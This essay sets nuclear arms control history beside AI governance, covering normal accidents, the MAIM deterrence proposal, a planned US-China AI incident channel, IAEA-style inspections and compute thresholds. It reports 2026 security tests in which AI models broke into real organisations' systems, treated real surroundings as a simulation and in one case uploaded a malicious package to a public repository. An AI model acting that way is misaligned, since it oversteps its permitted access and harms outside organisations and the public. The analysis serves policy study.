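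Maas also argues that organised groups of experts can bring about arms control. In the late 1950s and 1960s, American strategists and scientists developed the idea that missile defences could make war more likely. If one side could shoot down most of the other's missiles, it might dare to strike first, and its rival would build more missiles to get through. Some of these experts entered government, and others met Soviet scientists at the Pugwash conferences on nuclear weapons. When American officials proposed limits on missile defence in 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, thought it absurd to object to defence. Five years later his government signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each country to two defended sites.

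It is hard to say how much the experts contributed, because Soviet leaders also had reason to fear an American lead in missile defence. AI has a similar network in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists have met since 2023. Its members can give governments shared terms for negotiation, but many AI experts work for companies that profit from developing AI quickly.

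### Accidents under human control

Maas's remaining lesson concerns what the sociologist Charles Perrow called "normal accidents". Perrow studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station and concluded that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. In these systems, small failures combine in ways no designer foresaw, and the effects spread faster than operators can understand them. Adding safety devices may not help, because each one adds complexity.

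The political scientist Scott Sagan found many such failures in the American nuclear forces. In November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live computers of the North American air defence command, and its screens showed a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked the radars and satellites directly, found no missiles and called off the alert within minutes. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Maas concludes that many military uses of AI will remain open to accidents of this kind, and that promises of "meaningful human control" over them are therefore largely inadequate.

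The false alarms support him only in part, because human judgement kept them from escalating. But the officers had minutes to think and, in 1979, could check independent instruments. A person supervising AI systems that act in seconds may have neither the time nor the instruments.

In 2026 several AI models broke into real organisations' computers during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases involving its Claude models. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error gave the models internet access. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and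 the Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) report similar cases involving other companies' models.

In 1979, officers briefly mistook a simulation for a real attack. The models in the Anthropic cases made the opposite mistake and took real systems for a simulation. As in Perrow's theory, an ordinary mistake combined with another problem, an instruction that had become false, and caused harm before the people in charge stopped it. But Perrow's theory concerns accidents that nobody could reasonably foresee, and a wrongly connected test network is foreseeable. Testers could cut the connection physically or check it before every run. The incidents therefore support Maas's doubts about human supervision more than the claim that such accidents are inevitable.

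Maas accepts that there are "key differences" between nuclear weapons and AI but still considers the lessons essential. The differences most weaken his argument about norms, because AI is very useful and easy to adopt quietly. They hardly affect his argument about accidents, which applies to any complex, fast-moving system.

### Deterrence and MAIM

By the mid-1960s the United States had enough missiles in submarines and hardened silos to survive a surprise attack and destroy the Soviet Union in return. The Soviet Union soon had a similar force. Neither could gain by striking first, a situation known as mutual assured destruction.

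*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposes an AI version of mutual assured destruction called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one country made a bid for superintelligence, its rivals would fear that it might succeed and dominate them, or lose control of the system and endanger everyone. They would therefore threaten to sabotage the project. They could begin with spying and covert interference, move on to cyberattacks that ruin training runs or damage chips, and bomb data centres as a last resort.

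Hendrycks and his co-authors think large AI projects are so easy to disrupt that the great powers already deter one another, because each can sabotage a rival's attempt to get ahead. They expect this situation to be stable because a government that foresees sabotage gains little by racing, and its rivals have no need to attack while it holds back. To make war less likely, they suggest that governments tell each other how they would respond to particular actions, and that companies build large data centres away from cities.

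MAIM requires rivals to notice a project before it succeeds. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that intelligence agencies watching chips and data centres could miss an advance in algorithms that reduced the need for both. They could also mistake a harmless project for a dangerous one, leading to an unnecessary attack. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics, Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja point out that a leading project involves many people and much digital communication, which gives spies many ways to get information.

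Governments would also have to agree, at least tacitly, on what is forbidden. David Abecassis of MIRI argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that a line close to superintelligence would leave too little time to act, so states need an earlier and clearer one. Hendrycks and Khoja point to AI systems that carry out AI research with little human involvement, which could suddenly accelerate progress. They add that deterrence has worked before without perfectly sharp lines. But companies are automating their research gradually, so a rival would have to decide how much automation justifies risking a conflict.

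In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), three analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, worry mainly that an attack on a data centre could bring retaliation and then war between nuclear powers. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a country threatens to attack a rival that has not yet attacked anyone, whereas in nuclear deterrence it threatens to respond to an attack that everyone would notice. Defenders of MAIM argue that sabotage can start small, and that an unrestrained race to superintelligence would be more dangerous.

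Attempts to stop other countries' bomb programmes are a closer precedent for MAIM than mutual assured destruction is. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964 but decided against it. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger, secret programme to enrich uranium. Governments have been reluctant to attack strong rivals, and weaker ones have learned to hide their programmes. Sabotage might still delay an AI project, but saboteurs would have to repeat it because developers can keep copies of a model's weights and resume training.

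### The 2026 dispute over AI arms control

The historian Niall Ferguson wants the United States and China to negotiate limits. He compares the present to the period between 1945 and 1949, when only the United States had the bomb. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software, and China had nothing comparable. Ferguson fears that Chinese leaders might respond by taking control of Taiwan and its chip factories before the United States could use its lead against them.

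He notes that the Soviet Union would not discuss limits during the Cold War until it had caught up. He expects China to discuss them while it is still behind, because its weakness leaves it exposed to American action now. But Stalin refused a deal in 1946, when the Soviet Union was behind, and Chinese leaders could likewise fear that a deal would make their inferiority permanent.

Ferguson is more persuasive when he proposes that the two countries use their joint lead to keep models as capable as Mythos from spreading. The superpowers cooperated on nonproliferation in the 1960s while their own arsenals were still growing, because neither wanted more nuclear states. But time is short. Ferguson cites Anthropic's estimate that others would match Mythos within six to 18 months.

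Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, expect that China would cheat on any AI treaty while American courts and agencies enforced it at home. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's record under nuclear treaties. They also consider compliance nearly impossible to verify, because the same model can write a legal brief, draft a phishing campaign and help design a protein without any change an inspector could see. They propose instead that the United States and its allies deny China advanced chips and the tools to make them.

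The Soviet record is more mixed than Dodge and Hochberg allow. The Soviet Union ran a vast secret germ-weapons programme in violation of the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections. Under the 1987 missile treaty, which had intrusive inspections, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, although Russia broke the treaty decades later. Cheating is thus a strong argument against AI limits that nobody can check, but a weaker one against limits that inspectors can verify. Denying China chips is also difficult to enforce. Dodge and Hochberg themselves describe an alleged smuggling scheme in Singapore and Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services.

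### The alert channel

A more modest agreement was already under discussion. On 20 September 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials in New York that each country warn the other about serious AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the proposal. Leaving them out made the proposal easier to accept, since neither country had to give up any capability.

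Within a week, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi in Washington, both governments announced that they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with a round of talks by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that they did not explain which incidents would call for a warning or what the warning would contain. On 10 November Bessent still described the channel as a plan. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. There, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Trump warned that regulation could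 hamper innovation and Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

Some commentators have compared the AI channel to the Cold War "red telephone", which was a teleprinter line. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up that line in June 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous, and had it working ten weeks later. By early December 2026, ten weeks after the Washington summit, neither government involved in the AI channel appeared to have announced that it was open or that the November talks had taken place.

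A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a more useful model for the details of an AI agreement. It required each country to notify the other immediately of any unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation, and of unidentified objects detected by its missile-warning systems. An AI agreement could similarly list events that require a warning, such as a model breaking into another country's computers during a test. But the government sending the warning would first have to learn of the incident from a private company.

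## The IAEA, the NPT and proposals for an "IAEA for AI"

Under the planned alert channel, the United States and China would each report on themselves. The IAEA also starts with governments' own reports, but it sends inspectors to check them. People who want an international body for AI often cite the IAEA because of these inspections.

### What the inspectors do

President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN in December 1953. It opened in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear technology and guard against its military use. Elisabeth Röhrlich, a historian of the agency, writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that Eisenhower also hoped to draw public attention away from the military uses of nuclear technology and to shape the new world order.

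The agency's checks are called safeguards, and they start with a declaration. A government lists its nuclear material and the plants that hold it, and gives the agency each plant's design. The plant's operators keep accounts of what comes in and goes out. From time to time they measure everything on site, which shows how much is missing:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − removals − closing stock

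A plant's plutonium accounts rarely balance exactly, because nobody can perfectly measure the plutonium in pipes and tanks. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. If a plant separates 8 tonnes a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, its accounts could be wrong by 80 kg, enough for about ten bombs.

The agency therefore uses physical checks as well as accounts. Its inspectors put seals on containers to show whether anyone has opened them, and install cameras that record between visits. When they return, they count and weigh items, measure radiation and take samples for laboratories to analyse. A cloth wiped along a wall can pick up particles of enriched uranium too small to see.

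If the agency finds a discrepancy, it asks the government to explain. Its board of 35 member states can then declare that the country has broken its agreement and report it to the UN Security Council. The agency cannot force its way into a site or impose sanctions.

### Iraq and North Korea

In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's declared reactor site about twice a year and found its material in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was working on uranium enrichment in undeclared buildings, some of them on the same site. Inspectors discovered the scale of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the Security Council gave them far wider powers. In 1997 the agency introduced the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice in countries that sign it.

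In North Korea, inspectors found evidence of cheating, but other governments failed to act on it. In 1992 the inspectors' samples showed that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea refused to let them inspect two suspect sites, and in 1993 the IAEA's board reported the country to the Security Council, which asked it to comply but imposed no sanctions. A deal with the United States froze the programme for some years. North Korea then expelled the inspectors in 2002, left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

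Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, still call the agency's safeguards extraordinarily successful, arguing that the agency has caught several other violators and helped to change their behaviour. An AI agency could also fail to detect violations or to stop them. Inspectors who visited only declared data centres could miss a secret one, and a report to the Security Council would achieve little if the violator were the United States or China, since each has a veto.

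### The bargain behind the inspections

For its first decade the agency had little to inspect, because it could check only the particular plants and materials that governments agreed to put under safeguards. The NPT of 1968 gave it most of its present work. The treaty recognized five nuclear states: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other country that joined renounced nuclear weapons and opened all its nuclear material to agency inspection. In return, these countries gained access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear states would negotiate disarmament in good faith.

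The NPT was weak at first. France and China refused to join until 1992, and several countries with weapons programmes also stayed out. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* compares the early treaty to a white picket fence.

In *Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance* (2025), Benjamin Boudreaux and his colleagues at RAND ask why the NPT succeeded when the Baruch Plan had failed. The Soviet Union had rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. As Hatz reports, the researchers conclude that the NPT became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both gained from stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what "AI stability" would mean and see a benefit in restraint.

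The dates fit this explanation. Serious negotiations began in 1965, when the Soviet Union was building a force that could survive an American attack. But vulnerability was probably not enough. Soviet leaders badly wanted to keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands, and the talks moved faster once the United States dropped a plan for a NATO nuclear fleet with West German crews. The treaty also let both superpowers keep their arsenals. An AI agreement that let the United States and China keep their best models while restricting everyone else would similarly appeal to them, though companies and other countries would have more to lose than most states did in 1968.

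Governments founded the IAEA without waiting for mutual vulnerability, 11 years before the NPT. They gave it limited powers at first, then strengthened it after the treaty and again after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. Röhrlich observes that states adopted the instruments they were willing to accept rather than the most foolproof ones available. A weak AI agency might therefore be worth having early, provided its members were prepared to give it more authority later.

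### From an inspectorate to a US-led forum

In its 2023 post, OpenAI proposed an agency with strong powers from the time it opened. It would cover any project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. It could require audits, inspect systems, test whether they met safety standards and restrict how widely developers deployed them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and his two co-authors thought that tracking compute and energy use might make this feasible. Companies would first adopt some of the rules voluntarily, and then individual countries would enforce them. Smaller models would need no licences or audits. The post also suggested that developers could agree to limit how fast AI capability grew each year.

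Altman raised the idea again in New Delhi in February 2026. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026), he said the world might need "something like the IAEA for international coordination of AI", able to respond rapidly as circumstances changed. He did not mention inspections or a threshold. He spent more time on the danger of one company or country controlling AI, and accepted that some things would go wrong if control were shared.

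By June he was describing a different kind of body, an international forum that might set standards for advanced models. He suggested it at a G7 lunch in France, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said afterwards that the forum would bring democratic countries together and help them keep their access to frontier models. Those countries had reason to worry, because the US government had cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models the week before. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, likened the forum to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators but cannot compel them.

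In the Financial Times on 1 July, Altman set out the plan for a US-led forum that would assess AI's capabilities and risks and make the technology available to countries and companies that followed its rules. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that he named the IAEA as a model, alongside aviation safety rules and financial standards, but did not say how the rules would be enforced. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) urged governments to accept the companies' offer, provided the results were binding.

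Altman's plan had thus changed from inspecting every large project to rewarding those who cooperate. The reward resembles the NPT's offer of peaceful technology, but the new plan has no clear counterpart to the inspections that countries accepted in exchange. The Soviet Union helped found the IAEA, but an American-led forum of democracies would exclude China, whose AI projects worry American officials most. OpenAI would benefit commercially because it sells the technology that members would be guaranteed.

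Offering access can also backfire. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, notes that Atoms for Peace probably sped up the spread of nuclear weapons even as it laid the foundations for controlling them. India, for example, made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has moved in a similar direction to Altman. In an interview that AI Frontiers described in 2025, he responded to a question about Oppenheimer by calling for an international institution and citing the IAEA. In July 2026 he instead proposed a US-led standards body. According to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026), companies would give the body their new models 30 days before launch, and it could coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks. Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026)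 reports that Hassabis modelled it on FINRA, through which the American securities industry regulates its own brokers. The proposed body would have a more definite power than Altman's forum, but it would be less like an agency in which rival governments check each other.

The UN has continued to pursue the broader aim. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that on 23 November 2026, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common ways to evaluate and verify those risks. He compared AI with nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) quotes him naming nuclear energy, aviation and medicine as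 technologies that earned trust because governments held their makers to account.

Governments and companies have so far agreed to much less. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The document sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and neither the United States nor China signed it. China also wants to build its own AI institutions, as Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes.

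### Whether chips can stand in for plutonium

Inspectors from an AI agency would need something to count, and in most proposals they would count chips. Few companies can make advanced chips, so the agency could record each one as it left the factory. The largest data centres are also hard to hide because they draw hundreds of megawatts. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) is the main study that is hopeful about verification. According to Hatz's summary, it concludes that verifying AI agreements could become no harder than the checks that worked in nuclear arms control, if inspectors concentrate on hardware and governments develop the methods and precedents in advance.

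The most detailed plan of this kind is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence. The draft treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in total, and require approval and monitoring for those that use between 10²² and 10²⁴. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

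The time a run takes depends on the number of chips, their speed and the share of that speed that the developer achieves in practice, called utilisation:

time = operations ÷ (chips × speed × utilisation)

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second in training. At 40 per cent utilisation, the formula gives these times:

| Number of chips | Time for 10²² operations | Time for 10²⁴ operations |
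|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years |
| 80 | 4 days | 1 year |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days |

The 16-chip limit therefore achieves its main purpose, since someone with an unmonitored cluster would need five years to reach the banned amount of computation, though only 18 days to reach the level that requires approval. Large sites are a different problem. The IAEA aims to detect missing plutonium within about a month, but a data centre with 10,000 chips (last row) could complete a forbidden run in three days. Inspectors would need to watch such sites continuously, so the draft treaty gives them ongoing physical access to the chips. A run of 10²⁶ operations, closer in size to frontier training runs, would still take the same 10,000 chips more than nine months.

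These times assume that a dangerous model will always need the same number of operations. Suppose such a model needs 10²⁴ operations today, so 80 chips could train it in a year. If better algorithms cut the requirement to a fifth, 16 chips could train it in the same time. If the requirement halved every year, it would fall to a fifth in less than two and a half years, whereas bomb designers cannot keep reducing the plutonium they need in this way.

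Scher and colleagues know this, so their treaty also restricts research into better algorithms and lets members change the thresholds. But inspectors would find it harder to detect banned research than to count chips, and lower thresholds would catch more harmless work. The thresholds are already strict. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models that anyone could download in 2025, each took four or five times as many operations to train as the treaty would allow for a new model.

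AI Frontiers argues that chip controls can only buy time, because they give the countries they exclude a reason to develop substitutes. It adds that countries would need restricted chips less if free models were good enough for most business and military uses. Afina and Lewis conclude that IAEA-style safeguards would not work for AI, because bomb materials leave unique physical traces, while software is intangible and spreads widely. Their objection is strongest once a model exists, since training a frontier model still depends on large, visible collections of hardware.

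Tracking chips would not stop the spread of models whose weights anyone can download, and these models have continued to improve in 2026. Amazon released one, Ergo, in December. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Ergo completed 65 per cent of tasks on Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which completed 85 per cent. A Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, beat Ergo on two coding tests.

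Developers can also copy much of what a stronger model can do without getting its weights, by training a new model on its outputs, a method called distillation. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of doing this on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an American official said Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Even if it is only one factor, distillation lets a company gain some of the benefit of a rival's chips without owning them, whereas a country cannot obtain plutonium by studying what another country's plutonium does.

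### When a nuclear-style regime would suit AI

Vermeer, a researcher at RAND, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He thinks a regime like the nuclear one may suit AI if it poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that authorities can monitor and control. Rival countries would also have to agree that certain risks need limiting.

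The condition about harm is easier to defend now than when he wrote. In 2023 Afina and Lewis could say there was no hard scientific evidence of catastrophic risk from AI. Mythos Preview's discoveries and the 2026 break-ins during security tests show that AI can do serious damage, but they don't show that it threatens human survival.

The condition about resources holds for training frontier models but not for using them. Physical control is also only partly possible. Governments could track most new advanced chips, but they would also have to find those already sold, and they cannot control weights or algorithms to the same degree.

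Agreement is the condition furthest from being met. The United States and China have accepted in principle that they should talk about AI incidents, but neither has offered to let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

For AI that is dangerous but easy to build, Vermeer prefers the example of genetic engineering. In the 1970s biologists voluntarily paused some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. In 1975 about 140 people, including five Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules that allowed the work to resume. But those scientists were a small community that broadly agreed on the risks. When AI researchers and executives called for a pause in 2023, many of the signatories ignored it.
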